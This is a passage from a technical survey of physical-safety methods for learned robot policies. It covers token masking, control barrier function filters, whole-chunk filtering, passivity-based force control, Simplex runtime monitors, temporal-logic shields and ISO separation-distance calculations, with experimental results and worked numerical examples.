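Researchers have used constrained decoding for robot manipulation, mostly for purposes other than physical safety. In *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used it on FAST tokens to ensure that every sequence decodes to a valid chunk within a fixed number of tokens. Each token contributes a known number of wave coefficients, and the total must match the size of the chunk exactly. They calculate in advance a table of which totals can be reached with each number of tokens,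 then use it during decoding to mask any token that would make the required total unreachable. In simulated tests on a single arm, removing this constraint lowered task success.

This mask checks ahead to the end of the sequence, and the lookup takes little compute because coefficient counts add up. No table made in advance could cover collisions, because whether the hand hits the vase depends on the combined effect of all the tokens and on where the vase is.

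Three other recent systems constrain robot arms' actions, but none masks motion tokens to keep the arm away from an obstacle or a person. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes an arm policy that writes its movements as ordinary text, with a grammar that rejects malformed numbers and stray words. The grammar would still accept a correctly formatted command to move through a person. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) writes physical rules for manipulation in STL and achieved 80% safe success across 49 combinations of simulated task and rule. It enforces the rules with a separate planning and monitoring system and does not change the policy's token probabilities. *X-Safe* (2026) uses the term "action masking" for arms, but its mask is a function that corrects numerical action sequences to keep joint positions within regions that are probably free of collisions.

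For policies with FAST tokens or learned codebooks, it is more practical to let the model finish a chunk, then decode it and check the whole path. If the chunk fails, the program can draw another, repeating until one passes. At the level of a single chunk, this samples exactly from Q, while masking one token at a time does not. But the model must generate about nine chunks on average when 11% of its chunks are safe, as in the example with tokens A and B, and a hundred when 1% are safe.

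## The case for correcting commands after decoding

Drawing another chunk helps only if the policy sometimes produces a safe one. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested this in simulation with π0.5, which generates motion by flow matching. When the policy's first chunk would have broken a safety rule, Bolla drew 64 candidates from the same situation. All 64 broke a rule in 43% of these cases on one set of tasks and 44% on another.

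A safety filter can command movements that the policy does not offer. It changes the decoded command just enough to satisfy the constraint. Since it needs neither tokens nor probabilities, it works with every kind of policy, even one whose owner gives customers no access to its logits. It requires no retraining, and an operator can add a new hazard on the day of operation. Its advocates also value its guarantee, a theorem about where the robot's hand can be rather than which tokens the model can output.

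Filtering after decoding also avoids the problem masking had with the vase, because the filter receives all three displacements together and can check the complete step.

### Limiting the approach speed

Suppose that h, the function that defines the safe set, is the distance between the hand and an obstacle. If a filter waited until h reached zero before intervening, the hand's momentum would carry it into the obstacle. A control barrier function (CBF) instead limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the hand gets closer:

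dh/dt ≥ −α · h

The developer chooses the constant α, in units of 1/s. The condition keeps the hand in the safe set because it prevents the product h · e^(αt) from decreasing. The derivative of this product is e^(αt) · (dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt). This lower bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so a hand that starts outside the obstacle stays outside.

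Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *VLSA* using Nagumo's theorem. Roughly, under this theorem, a system cannot leave a set if its velocity never points outwards at the boundary. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, which rules out outward motion.

To apply this to a robot, suppose that the command is a velocity u and the obstacle is still. By the chain rule, dh/dt = ∇h · u, where the gradient ∇h is the direction in which h grows fastest, directly away from the obstacle. The filter then solves this problem:

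minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h · u ≥ −α · h

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints, and computers solve small ones quickly. With a single constraint, the filter leaves the policy's command alone if it meets the condition. Otherwise, the filter removes just enough of the speed towards the obstacle to meet the condition and keeps the sideways motion.

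If the gap is 2 cm and α is 10 per second, the hand may approach at no more than 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 m/s. If the policy requests 0.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways, the program reduces the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. After a step of 0.05 s, the hand has moved 1 cm closer, leaving a gap of 1 cm. The limit is now 0.1 m/s, so the next step covers at most 0.5 cm. The gap can at most halve at each step. If the hand had been 10 cm away, the limit would have been 1 m/s and the request would have passed unchanged.

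The proof assumes that the filter updates the speed continuously, which would leave 1.2 cm after 0.05 s. Holding the speed for the whole step leaves 2 mm less, and with a larger α it can cause a collision. With α = 30, the limit at 2 cm is 0.6 m/s, so the filter allows the requested 0.5 m/s, which moves the hand 2.5 cm in one step. A filter that updates in steps therefore needs a condition on h at the end of each step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(t), where 0 < γ ≤ 1. In the 2 cm example with α = 10, γ is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

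The proof also assumes that the hand reaches each commanded speed instantly. A hand that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at α times its speed, which is 2 m/s² at 0.2 m/s and 5 m/s² at 0.5 m/s. The hand in the earlier braking example could decelerate at no more than 5 m/s², so above 0.5 m/s the developer has to choose a smaller α or include the hand's speed in h.

Staying in the safe set doesn't guarantee progress. If the policy aims straight at a flat obstacle, the filter slows the hand as it approaches the surface without steering it around, because any sideways movement would make the corrected command differ more from the requested one. Kapoor and colleagues' objection to filtering therefore applies to continuous commands as well.

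### From a camera image to a keep-out region

To calculate h, the filter needs the obstacle's position and shape. Someone or something also has to decide which objects count as obstacles, since a filter that kept the hand away from everything on the table would also keep it away from the cup it should pick up.

In AEGIS, the system that Hu and colleagues describe, a vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image and names the single object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton". A detector called Grounding DINO then draws a box around that object in the image.

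Next, AEGIS uses depth measurements from two viewpoints to turn the pixels in the box into a 3D point cloud. It removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses this cluster. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, represents the hand and gripper.

The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, so AEGIS places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and uses the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid as h. As long as the plane lies between the two ellipsoids, they cannot overlap. The program tilts the plane as the hand moves so that the filter doesn't block more space than necessary. It uses α = 10 and corrects the policy's command 20 times a second.

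### Results on SafeLIBERO

Hu and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle beside the target object and one with it in the robot's path. Each of the 32 scenarios has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

The base policy was π0.5. In the main experiment, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. According to the *VLSA* project page, these runs restricted the hand to translation because most of the tasks need only a grasp from above. When the hand could also rotate, the share of collision-free episodes rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%.

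Filters usually reduce task success, so the increase is surprising. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered robot often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the target or blocks the way. But in the suite of long tasks, with rotation allowed, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

A collision doesn't end an episode in SafeLIBERO, so a robot can hit the obstacle and still succeed. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran AEGIS from its public code, using a different vision-language model to name the hazard, and counted the episodes that succeeded without a collision. These made up 15.1% of episodes without a filter and 49.8% with AEGIS. The collision rate in the rerun was 30.8%, close to the 31.1% implied by the original results with rotation, so the main safety result seems reproducible. The benchmark uses a strict test, counting a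 collision whenever the obstacle moves more than 1 mm in total along the three axes, whether or not the robot touched it directly.

AEGIS comes with a theorem that the hand will not collide with the obstacle, yet between a fifth and a third of the episodes contain a collision. Hu and colleagues' explanations for these collisions correspond closely to the theorem's conditions and scope.

| What the theorem requires or covers | Reported cause of collisions |
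|---|---|
| The system assesses the hazard correctly | The vision-language model names the wrong object |
| The representation of the obstacle is complete | The detector locates the object inaccurately |
| Cleaning the point cloud is precise | Cleaning removes real parts of the obstacle, so the ellipsoid is too small |
| The conclusion covers the hand only | Another part of the arm hits the obstacle |

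The third row reflects a design choice in AEGIS, which discards the outer fifth of the points whether they are noise or the rim of a bowl. This cleaning step can violate the theorem's requirement that the ellipsoid enclose the whole obstacle. Hu and colleagues plot h during an episode and show that it stays positive, but AEGIS calculates h from the estimated ellipsoids. If the real carton sticks out of its ellipsoid, the hand can hit the carton while h is still positive.

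The approach also appears to work on hardware, though Hu and colleagues give no counts. They ran two tasks, each at two difficulty levels, on a Franka Panda arm controlled by a version of π0.5. In their videos, the unfiltered policy hits the obstacles and the filtered one avoids them.

### Using the filter with action tokens

The same mathematics applies to token policies, because the proof does not depend on where u_policy came from. For binned displacements, the filter divides each decoded displacement by the step duration to get a velocity. For FAST or a learned codebook, the detokenizer must first decode the whole chunk, and the filter can then correct each step just before the robot executes it.

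The percentages carry over less directly because they depend on how often the policy heads for an obstacle and how well it recovers from a correction. Hu and colleagues applied AEGIS only to π0.5.

Recovery also depends on how the tokens encode movement. In the 2 cm example, the filter shortens a forward step from 2.5 cm to 1 cm. If each action is a displacement from the previous position, every later position in the chunk will be 1.5 cm short, and a grasp at the end will miss by that much. If the actions are targets measured from the start of the chunk, as in the policies of Yi and colleagues, the next command also covers the missing distance. The filter may have to intervene again, but the hand can still reach the intended position once the obstacle is out of the way.

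Bolla uses a different kind of filter and provides some evidence that corrections after decoding help token policies as much as other policies. Before each decision, Bolla's program copies the state of the simulated world and runs the policy's chunk of actions in the copy. If the chunk breaks a rule, the program tries 15 alternatives from the policy and, if those also fail, two short lifting motions. It then chooses the option with the fewest predicted violations. The rules cover pushing other objects, tilting a carried object, using excessive force and the arm colliding with itself.

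With π0-FAST, a token policy, this raised the share of safe episodes from 83.8% to 96.4% on one suite of LIBERO tasks and from 40.4% to 63.4% on another. These gains of 12.6 and 23.0 percentage points are close to the 11.5 and 23.5 points gained by the flow-matching π0.5 on the same suites. But the program had a perfect model of the world. When Bolla added errors to the object positions, with a median of about 3 mm, the gain for π0.5 on the first suite shrank by 70%. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from camera images.

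### Filtering a whole chunk

Training on safe demonstrations makes collisions much rarer but leaves some for a filter to prevent. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 75 simulated tasks, of which 60 are physical and 15 test whether models refuse dangerous instructions. In some of the physical tasks, the robot must move around a human hand holding an object. The training data consists of 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, and a motion planner generated most of their paths.

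The researchers trained eight VLA models on these demonstrations. In the hardest version of the hand tasks, which used hand postures and objects absent from the training data, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of trials and collided in 10.0%. OpenVLA, which uses binned tokens, never succeeded. The planner itself, which had exact information about the scene, succeeded in 87% of trials without a collision. In a separate comparison, a π0.5 model trained on demonstrations without obstacles collided in 60.3% of trials. Safe demonstrations therefore seem to help a lot, but a policy that collides near a human hand in 10% of trials does not satisfy a hard constraint.

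For use on real robots, Cui and colleagues add a filter that corrects all the actions in a chunk together. They argue that correcting each action separately can make the arm jitter, because the filter reacts to small changes from one step to the next. Their program chooses the actions u₀, u₁, … that minimise

Σ ‖uₖ − uₖ,policy‖² + λ Σ ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖² + ρ Σ ξₖ

subject to h(zₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(zₖ) − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0 at every step.

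Here zₖ is the predicted state at step k, and h is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle minus a chosen safety distance. The first sum keeps the chunk close to the policy's output, and the second keeps it smooth. The slack variables ξₖ relax the earlier stepwise barrier condition, so the solution can violate it, with a penalty weighted by ρ.

The choice of ρ determines whether the limit is hard. Suppose h is 2 cm, γ is 0.5 and the policy outputs a single 2.5 cm step towards the obstacle, so smoothness does not matter. The barrier condition allows 1 cm. For a step of u centimetres, with u between 1 and 2.5, the filter minimises (u − 2.5)² + ρ(u − 1), which is smallest at u = 2.5 − ρ/2 for ρ up to 3. With ρ = 0.5, the hand moves 2.25 cm, which takes it 2.5 mm inside the safety distance. With ρ = 3 or more, it moves exactly 1 cm, as under a hard constraint.

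Slack variables ensure that the program still returns an answer when no command meets every condition, which can happen with several obstacles or a fast-moving one. But to treat the filter as more than a soft constraint, an assessor would need to know ρ, for which Cui and colleagues give no value, and how often the slack was above zero.

The filter runs at the start of each chunk, and the robot then executes the corrected actions. If someone reaches into the workspace halfway through, the filter can't respond until the next chunk begins. A filter that checks every action can react sooner, even while the robot is still executing an old chunk.

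Cui and colleagues demonstrated the filter on a real arm with π0, another flow-matching policy. The task was to put a bowl on a plate with a bottle in the way. The unfiltered policy knocked the bottle over, and with the filter the arm went around it. They report no success counts, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

### Guarding the forearm and tracking the hazard

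AEGIS protects only the hand and fits an ellipsoid to the obstacle only once, at the start of an episode. Agarwal extended it to address both limitations. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each adds one constraint to the quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm are still unprotected.

Protecting the forearm is harder than protecting the hand because the policy commands only the hand's motion. An arm with seven joints can hold its hand still while the elbow swings, so a hand command doesn't fully determine where the forearm goes. Agarwal's program assumes that the joints move as little as possible for a given hand motion. The simulated arm's controller can move them differently, so the program predicts the forearm's position only approximately.

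The system follows a moving hazard by tracking small patches of the camera image, a technique called optical flow. Every five control steps, it shifts the centre of the hazard's ellipsoid by the measured movement but keeps the ellipsoid's original shape and orientation. The method assumes that the hazard stays at the same height and doesn't turn much.

Agarwal tested the system with π0.5 in six simulated conditions, one with a stationary hazard and five with a hazard moving at 5 cm/s. Each condition had 624 episodes. The table shows percentages averaged over the six conditions.

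| Method | Hazard disturbed | Robot touched hazard | Task success | Success without disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.6 | 53.9 | 62.9 | 29.4 |
| AEGIS | 35.7 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 44.9 |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27.3 | 13.2 | 61.4 | 50.4 |

The new filter disturbed the hazard significantly less often than AEGIS did, but its advantage in the last column was not statistically significant. In a separate test with stationary hazards and the same perception system, extending protection from the hand to the wrist and forearm lowered the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%.

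Agarwal also gave the filter the exact shape and position of the stationary hazards, which only a simulator can supply. Collisions still occurred in 21.9% of episodes when the filter guarded only the hand and in 14.4% when it guarded all five parts. These results suggest that, at least in Agarwal's version, a substantial number of collisions would remain even with perfect perception and a guarded forearm. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, had attributed AEGIS's remaining collisions mainly to perception "rather than the control logic", and better perception does help.

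Agarwal's description of the system suggests several possible reasons, including the unguarded elbow, the approximate forearm model, and the fact that the filter holds each command for a full control step. The robot also executes the policy's original command if the quadratic program has no solution, which leaves it unprotected when the constraints are hardest to satisfy. In that case, Park and colleagues' filter, which uses the policy's attention to identify the object the robot is reaching for, triggers an emergency stop.

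The program also leaves out the hazard's velocity, which can be dangerous near people. Suppose a person's hand is 2 cm from the robot and moving towards it at 0.3 m/s. With α = 10, the gap may close at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the robot has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster. A filter that treats the hand as stationary would let the robot advance at 0.2 m/s. The gap would then close at 0.5 m/s, shrinking by 2.5 cm in one 0.05 s step, and the robot would hit the hand.

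Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee. In tests on a real SO-101, a small, low-cost robot arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The difference in contacts is large, but 16 episodes are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

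### Tasks that require contact

A keep-out region is no use when a robot has to push a plug into a socket, because the distance between them has to reach zero. What matters then is how the robot responds to force. Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, make the hand behave like a mass attached to a spring and a damper:

M · dv/dt + D · v + K · x = F

F is the measured contact force, x is how far the hand has moved from its reference position, and v is its velocity. M, D and K are the virtual mass, damping and stiffness. If the hand is at rest 2 cm from its reference position, a stiffness of 500 N/m corresponds to a force of 10 N, and a stiffness of 2,000 N/m corresponds to 40 N.

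In this system, OpenVLA's network processes the image and instruction, but a small additional network replaces its action tokens. This network proposes which object to use, which stage the task is in, and values for M, D and K, so the VLA does not command the hand's path directly. A separate program checks the values of M, D and K 250 times a second.

The program is meant to keep the hand passive, meaning the hand cannot give out more energy than it has received or stored. Changing the controller's parameters can violate this limit. If the controller suddenly stiffens a compressed spring, the spring gains energy that nobody put in by pushing, and can release it as a kick.

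Before applying a proposal, the program limits each parameter to a fixed range, which for stiffness is 0 to 2,000. It then checks that there is enough damping for any increase in mass:

2D − (M_new − M_old)/Δt ≥ 4

At 250 checks a second, Δt is 0.004 s. Raising the mass from 1 to 2 therefore requires damping of at least 127. The program increases the damping if it can and otherwise reduces the change in mass.

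The program also tracks energy in what is called an energy tank. Damping adds to the tank, while increases in mass or stiffness draw from it. Raising the stiffness from 500 to 1,500 N/m with a displacement of up to 2 cm requires ½ × 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.2 joules, which the program multiplies by 1.2 for safety, giving 0.24 joules. If the tank has only 0.12 joules to spare, the program applies half of the change, raising the stiffness to 1,000 N/m.

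Cao and colleagues prove that, at each step, the energy stored in the spring, mass and tank grows by no more than the work done by the contact force, apart from numerical error. The proof holds for any finite proposal, provided displacement and speed stay within known bounds. In a test with 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, the program never violated the damping condition. Without the correction, 50.5% of the trials violated it.

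Passivity limits energy rather than peak force, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so a brief impact could still exceed a force limit. A separate monitor therefore slows the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stops it at 25 N, but it reacts to forces that have already occurred.

In 192 simulated trials of inserting a connector, the system never violated the passivity condition, but only 95.3% of the trials stayed within all force and passivity limits. When the researchers replaced the VLA's proposals with random ones in another simulation, that share fell to 79.2%. Staying within the force limits therefore depended on sensible proposals, although the energy guarantee may hold whatever the VLA proposes.

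On a real arm, the system inserted the connector in 27 of 30 trials. A conventional energy-tank controller succeeded in 18 of 30, and a version of the filter without the VLA's information in 11 of 30. None of the 90 trials exceeded a force threshold, so the experiment shows that the VLA's proposals help complete the task, but not which of the three controllers is safest. In a harder task, plugging in an electric-car charger, the system succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 4 of 30.

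Cao and colleagues also tested a filter on OpenVLA's own action tokens, running 1,200 simulated trials for each condition. When the robot executed the decoded commands directly, 73.1% of trials stayed within the safety limits. Correcting the commands first raised this to 82.7%, but the number of completed tasks rose only from 0 to 9. When the same underlying network proposed mass, damping and stiffness instead, every trial stayed within the limits and the robot completed 289 tasks. OpenVLA's tokens specify how far to move but not how firmly to press, and a filter that corrects the movement cannot add that information.

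## The case for an independent shield and safety envelope

The filters in the previous section rely partly on neural networks for safety. AEGIS needs a vision-language model to identify the right obstacle, and PaCo-VLA needs sensible proposals from its VLA to stay within its force limits. Many safety engineers want to remove this dependence. They assume that a learned policy could output any command at any moment, and they give final authority to a separate system that is simple enough to verify.

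Separating the shield from the policy makes verification easier, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A system that stops an arm before it hits a wall needs the arm's position, speed and braking ability, but not the task or instruction. Verifying that system doesn't get harder as the policy grows more complex, and developers don't have to repeat the work when they change the policy. The alternative is to verify the policy itself, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still describes as out of reach for realistic learned systems.

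In Hobbs and colleagues' opening example, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived. A collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To do this, the system had to predict the crash but didn't have to determine why the pilot wasn't responding.

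### Policy, monitor and backup

The standard design for such systems is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The untrusted policy normally controls the robot. A monitor checks the situation and, when necessary, switches to a backup controller, which is less capable but trusted. (The filter that Kapoor and colleagues compared with masking was a simple version of this, with turning on the spot as the backup.)

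The same idea works for ordinary software. A program can sort a list with a fast but unproven method, check that the result is in order and complete, and use a slow, proven method if it isn't. Motion is harder to check because the monitor has to approve a command before the robot moves.

One way to do this is to predict what would happen if the robot executed the policy's next command and then switched to the backup. The monitor accepts the command if the robot would stay within its limits throughout and end in a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. The hand in the earlier braking example moves at 1 m/s and needs 10 cm to stop. A command that keeps it at that speed for 0.05 s moves it another 5 cm, so it needs 15 cm in total. If the hand is 16 cm from a wall, the monitor accepts the command. The hand is then 11 cm away, so the monitor rejects another such command and the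 backup stops the hand 1 cm from the wall. The monitor doesn't need to predict the policy's later commands, because every command it accepts leaves room to brake.

Developers normally verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this step, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

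*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes a Simplex system that Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built for a small rover in the corridors of their laboratory. The untrusted controller was a small neural network that turned three distance measurements into a continuous speed and turning rate. It ran on a part of the rover's computer that had internet access. Software called a hypervisor isolated this part from another, without internet access, that ran the monitor, the backup controller and the connection to the motors.

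The monitor divides the space around the rover into three zones. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s when an obstacle is in the outermost zone and to 1 m/s when one is in the middle zone. An obstacle in the innermost zone triggers a stop, and a person has to give permission before the rover can continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the system triggered a stop within 100 ms, the time between laser scans. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed and the rover still finished the course. Nesti and colleagues show only individual runs, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't give a failure rate.

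The rover also shows how hard it is to make two systems fully independent. The network and the monitor both use distances from the same laser scanner, so both could miss a glass door that the scanner doesn't detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) says that simply duplicating a learned component offers limited protection because the copies can share faults, and that designers therefore combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

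Researchers have started to apply Simplex to VLAs. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), the policy drives a simulated car, and the monitor checks whether the policy's planned path agrees with the navigation command. The backup is a rule-based driver that receives a detailed map and the exact state of all other road users from the simulator. A real car has to estimate other road users' positions with its sensors, so its backup would be harder to trust.

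### Computing a shield from rules

A distance threshold can't express rules about the order or duration of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for automatically generating a runtime monitor, called a shield, from such rules. The developer writes the rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which resembles STL but works with statements that are true or false at each time step, and adds a rough model of how the surroundings can behave. A program uses the rules and the model to compute a shield that blocks or replaces any action that would lead to a violation.

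Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at one to two litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and flows out at up to one litre per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

The program treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the flows. It works backwards from the states that break a rule and marks every state from which the opponent could force a violation. The shield then blocks every action that could lead to a marked state. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add six litres and fill the tank before the valve may close again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve at three litres could empty the tank before the valve may reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches four.

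Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can supply a list of permitted actions before the policy chooses, which amounts to a token mask with look-ahead. It can also replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen, and for this they propose that the policy rank its options so the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one. This ranking largely answers Kapoor and colleagues' objection to fixed replacements.

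The shield provably leaves at least one action available at all times and blocks an action only if the surroundings, as modelled, could then force a violation. The safety guarantee also depends on the model. For example, if a faulty valve let in three litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank.

### When every action breaks a rule

A shield needs a permitted action in every state the robot can reach, whatever the surroundings do. Rules that always leave one are called realizable. For example, a developer might require an arm to stay at least 30 cm from people and inside a fixed box. If someone walks up to the arm when it is in a corner of the box, both moving and standing still break a rule, so no shield can enforce both rules. The developer could instead require the arm to be stationary whenever a person is within 30 cm, which is achievable if the arm starts braking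 early enough.

A shield's rules can leave a robot with no permitted action, and this problem can be hard to find by testing. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated navigation policies that output continuous speeds and turning rates. One set of rules prevented collisions. Another kept the robot from getting stuck in a loop by forbidding it to repeat a recent action in the same place. If the shield sorts actions into only three groups and the robot has just tried all three in one spot, the second set of rules leaves it no permitted action.

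Kim, Corsi and colleagues tested several versions of the loop rule for 500 episodes each. With the longest memory and the coarsest grouping of actions, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 episodes. It never ran out with the finest grouping, but a mathematical check showed that it still could. Zero failures in 500 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%, so testing alone could easily have missed the flaw.

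They then used a version that had passed the check. Without a shield, four trained policies collided in 1% to 4% of runs. The collision rules reduced this to zero but didn't raise the success rate, because the robots tended to move back and forth until time ran out. Adding the loop rule raised the success rate by two or three percentage points.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues also tested a policy without access to its distance sensors. It collided in 78% of runs and succeeded in 22%. With the collision rules alone, it had no collisions and succeeded in 40%. With the loop rule and a program that picked the permitted action closest to the policy's choice, it succeeded in 69% of runs but collided in 1%. The researchers attribute these collisions to obstacles that the shield's sensor beams missed. Their proof guarantees a permitted action for every sensor reading, but it doesn't cover obstacles that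 the sensors fail to detect.

### A shield for a walking robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies a shield to a simulated four-legged robot that follows instructions in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit command. Eight bits specify which feet touch the ground now and next, two specify the gait, and four set a speed level from 0 to 15. The other three control turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe conditions such as the terrain, slope, nearest obstacle and battery level.

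The command has only 131,072 possible values, each with a known meaning, so it works much like a single action token. It sets the gait and speed but not the exact path of each leg.

The rules limit speed to 3 on slippery ground, forbid galloping on slippery ground or steep slopes, and forbid jumping when the battery is low. Other rules involve time, such as a requirement to slow down after a period of high speed. The researchers' software computes the shield from these rules in advance and stores it as a table.

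Suppose the ground is slippery and the language model proposes a gallop at speed 12. The shield looks up this command with the sensor readings and a record of relevant earlier events. Because the command breaks two rules, the shield uses a precomputed function to find a permitted replacement, such as walking at speed 3. It passes permitted commands through unchanged. The record of earlier events lets the shield enforce rules such as stopping the robot if it keeps slipping for several steps.

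Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four types of robot in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. The table shows the total number of rule violations.

| Source of instructions | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Language model as planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the robot following a human operator broke a rule about once every 19 seconds of simulated time. The zero violations with the shield match the mathematical prediction, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. The simulator supplied readings in the shield's 20-bit format, and the simulated slopes changed no faster than the shield's model allows. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and the physics of foot contact among the problems to solve before using the shield on a real robot.

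Each shield check took 0.095 ms on average. (The paper also gives 3.6 ms for the language model's translation, without explaining how it could respond so quickly, but this doesn't affect the time for the check.)

In a test with odd instructions such as "Show us how nervous you are", the shield lowered the robot's average speed level from 10.95 to 7.08. Rodríguez and Sánchez don't report how often the robot completed a task.

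They suggest that the same shield could work with a VLA that outputs discrete commands with clear meanings. Binned displacements fit this description, but FAST tokens and learned codebooks don't. Describing the surroundings of an arm on a cluttered table would also take far more than 20 bits, and the computation grows quickly with the number of bits.

### The envelopes of industrial robots

Factories already use independent safety systems with conventional robots. These systems enforce a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on position, speed, force or separation. If a robot exceeds a limit, its safety controller triggers a protective stop. An envelope can restrict the workspace, as can a tokenizer whose bins cover a fixed box, but the safety system checks the robot's measured position rather than the commanded one. It therefore still works if the policy, the detokenizer or the motion controller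 produces an error.

The main international standard is ISO 10218. Its second part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), deals with complete robot installations. According to iTeh Standards, which distributes it, this part covers speed limits, restricted spaces, minimum separation distances, protective stops and monitored standstill, in which the safety system checks that a stopped robot does not move. The consultancy IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. One method from that specification keeps the robot away from people, and another allows contact but limits the force of that contact.

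The first method is speed and separation monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes installations in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both fields are clear and stops when someone enters the protective field. When someone is only in the warning field, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the inner boundary. If the boundaries are at 1 m and 2 m, the robot runs at half speed when a person is at 1.5 m.

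Power and force limiting allows contact, but *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) notes that the robot must limit both force and pressure. In a simple model, an arm with effective mass m hits a body part that behaves like a fixed spring of stiffness k, and the arm's kinetic energy ½mv² becomes spring energy F²/(2k). The peak force, F = v√(mk), is therefore proportional to speed. With a mass of 4 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, an impact at 0.5 m/s produces about 158 N, and one at 0.25 m/s produces about 79 N. Pressure also depends on the contact area, so a knife that presses with the same force as a padded gripper can cause a much worse injury.

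### Calculating a separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person can cover before the robot has stopped. S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts braking, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. C is the distance a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

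Suppose that the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly for 0.3 s:

- S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
- S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- S_s = ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m

The person contributes 0.64 m and the robot 0.25 m, for a total of 0.89 m before the margins C, Z_d and Z_r. The factor of one half comes from assuming even braking, during which the robot's average speed is half its initial speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same simplification. At half the speed and the same deceleration, the robot would need only 0.49 m, mainly because it would stop sooner, giving the person less time to approach.

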